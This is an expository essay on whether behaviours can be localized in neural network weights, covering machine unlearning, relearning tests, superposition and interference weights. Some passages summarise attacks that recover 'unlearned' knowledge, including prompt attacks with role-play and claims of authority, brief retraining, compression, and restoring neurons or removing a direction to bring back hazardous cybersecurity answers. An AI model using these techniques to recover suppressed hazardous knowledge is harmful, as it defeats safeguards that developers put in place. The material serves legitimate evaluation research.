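Dar builds the retrained model into a stronger definition of his own, which he calls training set localization and describes as "extended (and unrealistic)". A model has this property if it comes with an algorithm that takes two sets of training examples, one to remove and one to add, and returns a model equivalent to one trained on the altered data. Dar writes the algorithm as A(S, S′), but S already stands for a set of weights here, so call the removed examples F and the added ones G. If T is the original training set, then

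A(F, G) is equivalent to a model trained on (T ∖ F) ∪ G

Suppose F contains every article that gives a company's founding year as 1998, and G contains the same articles with 1989 instead. The algorithm has to return a model that gives the new year and reflects whatever follows from it, such as the company's age. If F contains one example and G is empty, comparing the new model with the old one shows what that example contributed. Researchers call estimating this contribution training data attribution, and Dar notes that it is already notoriously hard at scale.

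Taken literally, the definition is too easy to satisfy. Retraining from scratch is such an algorithm, so any model whose developer kept the training data would qualify, however entangled its weights. The definition needs to limit the computation allowed in order to exclude this. It also needs to require that the algorithm change only a small, identifiable part of the model, or it isn't a definition of localization. Dar evidently intends this, since he proposes to find the neurons behind a behaviour and then retrain only those.

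"Equivalent" can't mean that the weights are identical, either. In the small layer at the start, a single training example changed six of the eight weights, so leaving one out would change almost all of them. Two training runs on the same data also end with different weights if they begin from different random values. Zeroing a set of weights will therefore almost never reproduce a retrained model's weights, and at most it can produce a model that behaves like a retrained one.

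### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning has a more careful definition of "equivalent", which compares probability distributions over possible models because training involves randomness. Let Train(T) be the outcome of training on T, and let U be the unlearning procedure, which receives the trained model and the forget set F. Unlearning is exact if U(Train(T), F) has the same distribution as Train(T ∖ F). Nobody could then tell, even by inspecting the weights, whether a developer had unlearned F or never used it.

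Approximate unlearning allows the distributions to differ by an amount that two small numbers, ε and δ, control. For every set W of possible models,

P[U(Train(T), F) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · P[Train(T ∖ F) ∈ W] + δ

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Let W be all the models that give the right birthplace for a certain person, and suppose that 2% of retrained models would do so by luck. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, an unlearned model can have at most a 2.3% chance of giving the right birthplace. If ε is 3, the limit is about 40%, which is hardly a guarantee. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

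W can be any set of models, including those that score below 79% on some unrelated task. The inequality therefore limits both residue and side effects, even in behaviours that nobody thought to test. But it has to be proved, and such proofs exist mainly for models far simpler than a language model, so researchers who work on language models rely on tests instead.

TOFU's Forget Quality is such a test. It compares an unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with those of a model never trained on them, and a high value means that a statistical test found no clear difference. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) examined how reliable this measure is. Several methods scored very well on it. A second language model then attacked the unlearned models with reworded questions, role-play and claims of authority, revising each prompt that failed. Most of the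 responses leaked some of the forgotten information, and the leak rate was not far below that of a model with no unlearning.

The test set contained only 40 questions, so a statistical test could easily miss a difference. The leak rate is also uncertain. An automated judge used a low threshold for counting a response as a leak, and human readers agreed with it in seven of ten cases. Some of those leaks may be good guesses. Running the same attacks on the retrained model would show whether they are.

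### Relearning tests

Blocking a behaviour anywhere before the output can lower its score, even if most of the weights responsible for it are intact, because the score measures only what reaches the output. To check whether traces of the behaviour remain in the weights, experimenters use a relearning test, in which they train the model a little more and see how readily the behaviour returns.

If an unlearned model regains the knowledge after further training, how much that shows depends on the training data. *BLADE* uses the most direct test, a single training pass over the forget set, and reports that this weakens both its own method and a strong rival. But the forget set contains the answers, so training on it would teach some of them to any model. A fair test also needs a control model that never had the knowledge and gets the same training. If the unlearned model recovers the answers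 in 50 steps and the control takes 400 to learn them, the difference is evidence that some of the knowledge was left behind.

Another solution is to train on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that can't be inferred from them, as *Mechanistic Unlearning* did with its edited facts. If accuracy on the untaught facts rises from 25% to 70% in the unlearned model while a control stays at 26%, those answers must have been in the weights, because the training data didn't contain them. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger used this design in 2024 and recovered 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning. They also warned that unlearning may look more robust than it is when the facts came from an extra round of fine-tuning rather than from the original training. TOFU uses this kind of fine-tuning to add its invented authors.

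The retraining data can be even less similar to the forget set. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, separates training on data like the forget set from training on a different but related dataset. Using related data is a less realistic attack for someone who already has the original material, but it is a better test of what unlearning left behind, because the data supplies less of the information that was meant to be removed.

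Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered without any training. In *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, another LessWrong post, compressing an unlearned model brought the knowledge back, and the standard measures did not detect a problem. This could happen through rounding. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding to one decimal place would turn either value into 0.5 and erase the change. Compression adds no facts about the target, so any knowledge that returns was still in the model.

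These tests suggest a stricter tolerance. A developer can measure residue after k steps of retraining, rather than right after the removal, and state k. A company that never releases its weights might set k to zero, since its users can't retrain the model, but a company that publishes them has to assume a large k. Even if one attempt to recover the behaviour fails, another with different data or a longer run might still succeed.

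Relearning also shows the danger of looking for the smallest set of weights that lowers a score. In *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared choosing which components to change by their known role in recalling facts with choosing them by an automated search for important components. The automated searches needed smaller edits, but the unlearning was much less robust. A search that rewards a low score and a small edit will tend to find a convenient place to block the behaviour, which may leave most of the underlying mechanism intact.

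### Inside 23 unlearned models

Relearning tests reveal traces of what was removed without showing where they are. In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*) looked for these traces directly in publicly available models that various methods had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

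The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 four-choice questions. 新智元 reports that the study scored each model in two ways. In the usual method, the model is given the options and picks a letter. Some models scored close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and with so many questions luck should account for only about two points either way. The other method removes the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

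"Most" means more than half, which is already a lot of residue. If the original model would have ranked the right answer first on all of these questions, and chance is 25%, a score just over 50% leaves a residue of about a third. A model with that score might have shown almost no residue on the letter test.

The study found that training had hidden the answers in two main ways. Nothing suggests that the models withhold them on purpose. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test had made cybersecurity text act like a trigger that disrupts the network's subsequent computation. Others, including gradient ascent and a method called TAR, let the computation proceed until the right answer was emerging in the middle layers, then suppressed it near the output. They did this largely by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, by factors of 3 to 50, or in the hundreds for TAR.

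Two interventions support this account. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, and in several models, restoring a few dozen of them to their state before unlearning brought some suppressed answers back to first place. This result alone leaves some doubt, because restoring the neurons could also have restored part of the missing knowledge. The second intervention is stronger evidence. In models produced by two methods, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the network.

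K-FADE and CUT also affect how to interpret the headline figure. Their models began below 50%, so they are presumably among the nine that seemed to have lost most of their knowledge. In at least some of those nine, then, the knowledge was also still present but hidden.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to some of the methods. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight of them with altered prompts and found that TAR held up well. The models' answers also agreed closely with the probabilities behind them, which suggested that a change of answer format wasn't concealing much. The two results are compatible if TAR's suppression near the output is strong enough to withstand rewording, because Shone and Dunlap could change the network itself and not just the input.

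The 2026 study is limited to one field of knowledge, and ranking the right answer first among four is much easier than using the knowledge to break into a system. There is also no version of these models that never read about cybersecurity to compare them with. Such a model might score above 25% just by preferring answers that sound plausible, in which case the 14 models would retain somewhat less knowledge than a comparison with chance suggests. This objection doesn't apply to the jump in the K-FADE and CUT models, because the questions were the same before and after and only one direction had changed.

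## Why does superposition make behaviours share weights?

Dar calls exact localization an ideal because of superposition, which is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. Networks usually represent a feature as a direction. If the activations at some point are a list of d numbers, the feature adds its own list of d numbers, scaled by how strongly it is present. At most d directions can be perpendicular to each other, so when a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions overlap. Anything that reads one of these features then also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, an unwanted effect called interference.

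Earlier researchers had suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained a network to compress five numbers into two and then recover all five. Each number stood for a feature, and some features counted for more in the loss than others. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

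Rare features can share space because they seldom occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider the smallest case, where a network has a single number in which to store two independent features. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, a network that reserves the number for one feature misses the other on 1% of inputs. If it instead stores one feature as +1 and the other as −1, it fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens on 0.01% of inputs.

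For a network without ReLU, Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a loss of roughly this form, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and Iᵢ is its importance:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The product wᵢ·wⱼ is the overlap of two directions, computed by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. For directions of length 1, the overlap is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Representing another feature lowers the left-hand sum, but overlaps raise the right-hand sum. In a purely linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it causes. A ReLU at the output changes this because it turns negative interference into zero, and a small negative constant added before the ReLU lets it do the same to weak positive interference.

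Localization concerns weights rather than the activation directions discussed so far, so we next look at what happens in a layer that has to process features in their compressed form.

### Three behaviours in two dimensions

Take three features whose directions have length 1 and lie 120° apart in a plane:

- v₁ = (1, 0)
- v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
- v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Any two of the vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ have an overlap of −0.5. The layer starts as the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every input unchanged. Behaviour 1 is returning v₁ when given v₁, and behaviours 2 and 3 are defined the same way for v₂ and v₃. A behaviour's strength is the overlap between what the layer returns and what it should return, so all three behaviours start with a strength of 1.

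| Edit to the matrix | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero the top-left entry | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Zero the bottom-right entry | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the direction v₂ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

When the top-left entry is set to zero, the layer turns v₂ into (0, 0.866), whose overlap with v₂ is 0.866², or 0.75. The remaining two entries are already zero, so the table covers every way of zeroing entries. None of them removes behaviour 2 without also removing the other two. Behaviour 1 is easier to remove only because its direction happens to lie along an axis.

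Subtracting the direction v₂ is a more precise edit. The layer then returns only the part of an input that is perpendicular to v₂, and the matrix's rows become (0.75, 0.433) and (0.433, 0.25). This removes behaviour 2, but it changes all four entries and still reduces each of the other behaviours by 0.25, the square of its overlap with v₂.

An editor who can also raise weights can do better by this measure. Setting the top-left entry to 0 and the bottom-right entry to 4/3 removes behaviour 1 and keeps the other two at a strength of 1. But the edit also increases the interference between those two, because the layer now turns v₂ into (0, 1.155), whose overlap with v₃ is −1 instead of −0.5.

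No edit to this matrix can remove behaviour 1 and leave the other outputs unchanged. The three directions add up to zero, so v₁ = −v₂ − v₃. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results, so any matrix that returns v₂ and v₃ unchanged must also return v₁ unchanged. The same argument applies whenever the target's direction is a weighted sum of the directions to be preserved. If a layer has far more features than dimensions, this is true of almost every feature.

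### A million behaviours

Now suppose there are n directions of length 1 in d dimensions. Subtracting vᵢ reduces behaviour j by the square of the overlap, (vᵢ·vⱼ)². The Welch bound, which has a short proof, sets a lower limit on the sum of these squares.

1. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix V and form S = VVᵀ, a matrix with d rows and d columns. The trace of S, the sum of its diagonal entries, is n, because each direction contributes 1.
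2. The rank of S, its number of non-zero eigenvalues, is at most d. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions, and they add up to the trace, n.
3. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the sum of (vᵢ·vⱼ)² over all i and j.
4. If d numbers add up to n, the sum of their squares is smallest when each is n/d, which gives d × (n/d)² = n²/d.

The squared overlaps therefore sum to at least n²/d. The directions' overlaps with themselves contribute n to this sum. Subtracting this n and dividing by the number of directions, also n, shows that removing one direction causes a total loss of at least n/d − 1 across the others, averaged over which direction is removed. For the three directions in the plane, this is 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, which matches the two losses of 0.25 in the table.

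Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same floor for any linear method of reading features, as long as it reads each feature at full strength. Feature directions don't need to be carefully arranged to come close to this floor. With the best linear method, randomly chosen directions came within 0.05% of it, while 40 matrices from trained models were 0.6% to 20% above it.

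With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, removing one direction weakens the others by a total equal to the strength of about 243 entire behaviours. Divided among the other 999,999 features, that is a loss of about 0.00024 each. The typical overlap between two directions is about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of 89°. An editor who tolerates an average loss of 1% could remove about 40 directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the layer's width, so the losses are even smaller in wider layers.

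These figures assume that the layer is linear and simply passes features on, and that all features are equally important. If some matter more than others, training may give them their own dimensions, so that removing one of them doesn't weaken the others, while the less important features are packed more tightly. The figure of 0.00024 is also an average. Two closely related features might overlap by 0.5, in which case removing one would weaken the other by a quarter.

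Each behaviour in the example also has only one direction, whereas a skill such as writing code may well depend on thousands of features. Subtracting 1,000 independent directions out of 4,096 would remove, on average, about 24% of each remaining behaviour. On this account, a single fact should be much easier to remove cleanly than a broad capability.

### What a threshold can absorb

Networks are not linear, and a threshold can completely hide small losses. Suppose we remove behaviour 2 from the earlier example of three directions in the plane by subtracting v₂. Suppose also that a later layer treats a feature as present if its reading, the overlap of the activations with its direction, is above 0.4.

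| Features present | Readings before removal | Readings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75, 0, −0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −0.75, 0, 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The removal is perfect as long as only one feature is present at a time, even though there are more features than dimensions. The later layer never detects feature 2, and it still detects features 1 and 3 because losing 0.25 leaves them at 0.75, which is above the threshold.

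The last row shows a side effect. When features 1 and 3 occur together, their directions add up to −v₂, so removing the v₂ direction erases both, although the later layer detected both before the removal. An experimenter who tested one feature at a time would miss this, because it appears in a combination of features that doesn't include the one removed.

The intact layer already has a similar limitation. If all three features are present equally, their directions cancel and the result looks like an empty input. Shi and colleagues note that no method of reading the layer can recover the features from that result.

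In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and randomly arranged directions, ten features of strength 1 typically add interference of about 0.05 to the reading of any other feature, far below a threshold of 0.5. With 1,000 features present, the interference is about 0.5, and the threshold no longer separates present features from absent ones. Removing one direction shifts a reading by about 0.00024 for each feature present, so it rarely changes a decision unless the reading was already very close to the threshold. But a language model's final output is a set of token probabilities, which small changes can alter because no threshold is applied to them. This is one reason to expect side effects that are tiny but not zero.

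### From shared dimensions to shared entries

Features can share dimensions without sharing weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, point out that in the original toy model of superposition, the features overlap but each weight is relevant to only one of them.

The network that stores five features in two dimensions has a matrix with two rows and five columns. The two entries in column 1 multiply only feature 1. The network computes its outputs with the transpose of the same matrix, where those two entries affect only the output for feature 1. Setting both to zero removes feature 1. The other four outputs don't change when feature 1 is absent from the input, and they get less interference when it is present. All five features share both dimensions, yet the two entries come about as close to Dar's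 definition as any set of weights could.

This is possible because the input has a separate number for every feature. Language models have a similar table at their input, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Liu and colleagues note that this table represents more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Zeroing a row erases the model's input for that token without changing the other rows.

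Later layers receive features already compressed into d numbers, as in the three-direction example, and each column of weights multiplies one of those numbers. With more than d features, at least two must contribute to the same number, so every weight in that column multiplies both. This sharing is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that both behaviours depend on the weight. If a threshold later discards the weight's contribution to one behaviour, changing the weight slightly will affect only the other.

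Behaviours can greatly outnumber neurons without sharing any weights. Suppose a layer has 100 input neurons, one for each of 100 people, and 100 output neurons, one for each of 100 languages. The weight from a person to a language is 1 if the person speaks it and 0 if not, so the 10,000 weights between these 200 neurons each store a separate fact. If Ana speaks Danish, zeroing the weight from her neuron to the Danish neuron deletes that fact and leaves the other 9,999 unchanged, even though each of those two neurons is involved in 100 facts.

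Behaviours can also share weights without superposition. For example, a layer that is again the identity matrix might carry only two features in two dimensions, with perpendicular directions (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707). Zeroing either diagonal entry halves both behaviours, but subtracting one feature's direction from the layer removes that feature's behaviour and leaves the other unchanged. The behaviours share entries only because their directions lie at an angle to the axes, and a change of coordinates would separate them.

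So superposition alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviours to share weight entries. Chrisman and colleagues nevertheless think it highly unlikely that the circuits in real models have separate weights, because that would limit how many circuits the weights could hold. They use "circuit superposition" to mean that circuits share weight entries or, more generally, correspond to overlapping directions in the space of all weights. Whether a network needs circuit superposition depends on how many behaviours it has to hold.

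### How many behaviours fit

If each of K behaviours has s weight entries of its own, the network needs at least K × s entries. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, so a million behaviours could have at most 16 each without sharing. If each behaviour needed as many entries as one column holds, only 4,096 behaviours would fit. Chang and Bergen's set for predicting the next token from the current one took up 0.17% of the weights they searched, so fewer than 600 sets of that size would fit without overlapping. When there are more behaviours than can fit, some have to share entries, whatever the training method.

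The count depends on s, and information theory gives some idea of how small s can be. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that compute new features from old ones. Each new feature is the AND of two inputs: it is present if both of them are. The same architecture has to be able to compute any ordered list of m such ANDs when given suitable parameters. If the network must never make a mistake, the proof is a matter of counting:

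- Even with a fixed collection of m different ANDs, there are m! possible orders, and each order is a different function.
- Different functions need different parameter settings, and b bits allow only 2ᵇ settings.
- So b must be at least log₂(m!), which grows in proportion to m log m.

For a million ANDs, this comes to 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per AND. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of n-by-n matrices, the total number of bits grows with n², so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Representing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into n dimensions grows exponentially with n.

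Adler and Shavit also show how to build networks that come close to this limit. Their design needs on the order of √m · log m neurons and uses thresholds to remove interference after each step so that errors don't accumulate. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit applies to an architecture that can compute every list in the family, and that a network built for one particular list could be smaller. The setting is also restricted to yes-or-no features, with only a few present at once.

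A matrix with n² entries and n²/log n features has about log n entries per feature, or 12 if n is 4,096, ignoring constant factors. Every feature could therefore have a few entries to itself, so the n²/log n bound doesn't show that features must share weights. They must share only if they use more entries than that, which they may well do, because spreading a computation over many neurons is a good way to average out interference.

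*Circuits in Superposition 2*, an Alignment Forum post that corrects the mathematics of *Circuits in Superposition*, shows how superposition can work for whole behaviours by packing many small networks into a large one. Suppose the large network has 4,096 neurons per layer and each small network has 16. If every small network had its own neurons, only 256 would fit. If they share neurons and at most z small networks are active at once, the limit is roughly (4,096/16)²/z². With z at 4, that gives 4,096 small networks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

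To keep interference down, the design copies each small neuron onto several large ones. With four copies, every large neuron serves 64 small networks. A weight between two small neurons becomes 4 × 4 = 16 entries, one for each pair of copies. Each small network has 256 weights per layer, so all 4,096 networks take up 4,096 × 256 × 16 entries, or about 16.8 million, which is the size of the large matrix. Each entry therefore serves only one small network on average. The design reshuffles the copies from layer to layer, so some entries will serve none and others two or more.

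Even the private entries are not isolated. An active network sends signals through the neurons it shares, and these signals leak into inactive networks and return as noise in the next layer. The design relies on inactive networks filtering out small amounts of noise, so it depends on thresholds as much as on the arrangement of the weights.

This network was built by hand, and trained ones may be much less orderly. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them zero or close to it, to protect neurons from irrelevant inputs. Ordinary training doesn't require weights to be sparse, and the more weights each behaviour uses, the fewer behaviours a network can fit before they have to share.

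### Which overlap is forced, and which is only economical?

When a network has more features than dimensions, the features' directions have to overlap by at least the Welch bound. If giving each behaviour its own weights would take more weights than the network has, some weights have to serve more than one behaviour. Any other sharing is optional in principle, though it may be what allows a network of a given size to do so much.

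*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The simpler way uses one neuron per pair, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Zeroing either of that neuron's two input weights removes its AND without affecting the others. With a million inputs, this method needs about 500 billion neurons.

In the version that uses fewer neurons, each neuron is connected to a random group of inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are present. To check whether both inputs in a pair are present, a later step averages all the neurons connected to both. Other pairs in the same groups sometimes activate these neurons too, but if few inputs are present at a time, the average is still close to correct. Each input weight is used for every pair in its group that includes that input, so zeroing input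 weights to delete one AND damages others. For a million inputs, the formula for the number of neurons gives about 25 billion, leaving out constant factors, so a network that kept the ANDs separate would need about 20 times as many.

Whether training finds such solutions can depend on the loss. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to 100 features. Trained on squared errors, the network avoided overlap by handling half of the features and dropping the rest. Trained on the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it handled all 100, though it somewhat weakened their outputs. Each feature then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

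Some overlap doesn't have this benefit. Shi and colleagues also report that neurons can come to respond to several features even in networks with enough dimensions for all of them. The random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and training may leave them there. So behaviours wouldn't necessarily be more separate in a larger network.

In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) make the much stronger claim that under superposition, no subset of parameters can isolate a capability from unrelated features. They study how training a model for one task damages its other abilities. The claim is also a criticism of their own earlier work, which tried to limit the damage by updating only the neurons relevant to the task.

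One argument rests on the assumption that each row or column of a weight matrix mixes features relevant to the target with at least some irrelevant ones. If so, any set of rows or columns chosen for the target will also involve irrelevant features.

But this conclusion is already contained in the assumption that every row and column serves both the target and something unrelated. Superposition guarantees only that directions overlap. In the toy model with five features, the column for feature 1 serves only feature 1. The argument also doesn't cover single entries. The row of weights for Danish is used for facts about 100 people, but each entry in it holds just one fact.

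Chen and colleagues are right about linear layers like the one in the three-direction example, where every edit that removes the target changes some other output. In other cases, much depends on the size of the irrelevant part. The same section of their paper describes rows and columns as extremely selective, with some devoted almost exclusively to general abilities. An irrelevant part greater than zero could mean a side effect of 75% or one of 0.024%, and a developer could easily accept the smaller one.

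## Do trained language models really share weights this way?

The case for shared weights so far rests on hand-built layers, counting arguments and networks with only a few features. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published measurements of interference between the weights of a small language model. Two months later, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. The two may both be partly right, because they examine different parts of the network.

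### Virtual weights and interference weights

Suppose a model has only two numbers in its residual stream. Each input token adds two numbers to the stream, and the model scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying the stream by two numbers that belong to that candidate and adding the results. If the input token "IN" adds (1, 2), the scores might be:

| Next token | Its two numbers | Score after "IN" |
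|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0) | 1 |
| T | (0, 1) | 2 |
| utions | (1, 1) | 3 |

Each score is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. Virtual weights are products of the model's stored weights and are not themselves stored.

In capitalized text, "E" and "T" often follow "IN", as in MACHINE and POINT, but "utions" never does. Yet "utions" gets the highest score after "IN", and no other choice of numbers for "IN" would fix this, because the score for "utions" is always the sum of the scores for "E" and "T". Changing the numbers for "utions" would alter its score after every other token, including "sol", which it does follow. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is an interference weight, which does nothing useful and exists only because useful connections use the same numbers.

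Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, argue that when features are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and recover them. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so only 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights should matter. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

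In this network, the two kinds of weight are fairly easy to tell apart by size. A harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a random pattern of connections to learn, produced interference weights as large as many useful ones. Olah and Turner distinguish the two kinds by removing one virtual weight at a time and checking whether the loss rises. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method for ranking the virtual weights in this kind of network by importance. Keeping the top of the ranking and zeroing the rest brought the loss below that of the original network, so the discarded connections had been increasing the loss.

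Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. They also deliberately gave the network too few dimensions, so the experiment shows how superposition would affect weights without showing that language models have it.

### A connection that only raises the loss

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The transformer has one layer, 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which must all fit into a stream of 256 numbers. That is 16 tokens per dimension, which is not unusually high for a language model.

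They trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the feed-forward layer using a larger number of more readable features. They then computed the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and found about 331 million, over a hundred for every actual weight.

Turner and colleagues scored these connections in two ways. Effectiveness is how much removing a virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss on average, so a negative value means the model predicts better without it. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but a typical virtual weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, and it takes a lot of data to tell which effect is larger. They therefore estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight, over about 537 million tokens, but estimated helpfulness mostly for samples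 of the weights.

The "IN" example comes from their model. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model push the score for "utions" back down. The connection is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

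If training could have adjusted this connection separately, nothing in the data would have made it large, so its size must come from entries that serve other connections. Training stopped while the loss was still falling, and a longer run might have shrunk the connection, but that wouldn't explain how it became the largest one from "IN".

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

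| Share of virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The loss at the end of training was about 3.33 nats, so even the increase in the last row is only about 2%. Removing 99% of the connections did serious damage. Nearly all the connections that remain longest are helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful connections are mixed together, and effectiveness can't separate them.

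In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% lowered the loss on average. Scaled up to the whole model, that is about 158 million helpful connections, or 54 for every actual weight. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of all virtual weights are enough to supply 90% of the total benefit. Even this stricter count gives about 8 million connections, nearly three per actual weight. On either count, many weights must serve more than one useful connection.

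It doesn't follow that they serve more than one behaviour. Turner and colleagues suggest that the model may group tokens and apply rules to the groups, such as a rule that word-ending tokens lead to tokens that begin new words. With 500 tokens of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, that single rule would show up as 500,000 helpful virtual weights.

A developer can't use the pruning results directly either, because, as Turner and colleagues point out, no edit to the stored weights corresponds to removing one virtual weight. The developer could remove one only in an expanded copy of the model in which every connection has its own number.

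### The evidence that neurons are clean

Researchers first suspected superposition because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons don't establish superposition. The usual methods for extracting features don't establish it either, since they can find readable features in networks that have no superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons can also look mixed when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with individual neurons.

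The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the network's polysemantic neurons came from ordinary faults in its architecture that overloaded the later layers. Few neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

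This is the essay's best evidence, because the mixing disappeared while the number of neurons stayed the same, so a shortage of neurons can't explain it. Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions were less specific, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had many for particular kinds, whereas superposition predicts that they would combine unrelated things.

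In the essay, Cammarata also withdraws evidence from earlier work with Olah. In 2019, the two found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and they took this to be storage in superposition. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing anything there.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open model. The figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of a single job, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages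 depend on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass, the loss rose by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron.

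Earlier in 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, the separately trained networks that many researchers use to untangle superposition.

The most direct evidence on shared weights comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion to their study of unlearned models. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the stream. They translated each neuron's output, a list of numbers, into recognizable concepts and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If neurons routinely combined unrelated features, that figure should be much higher.

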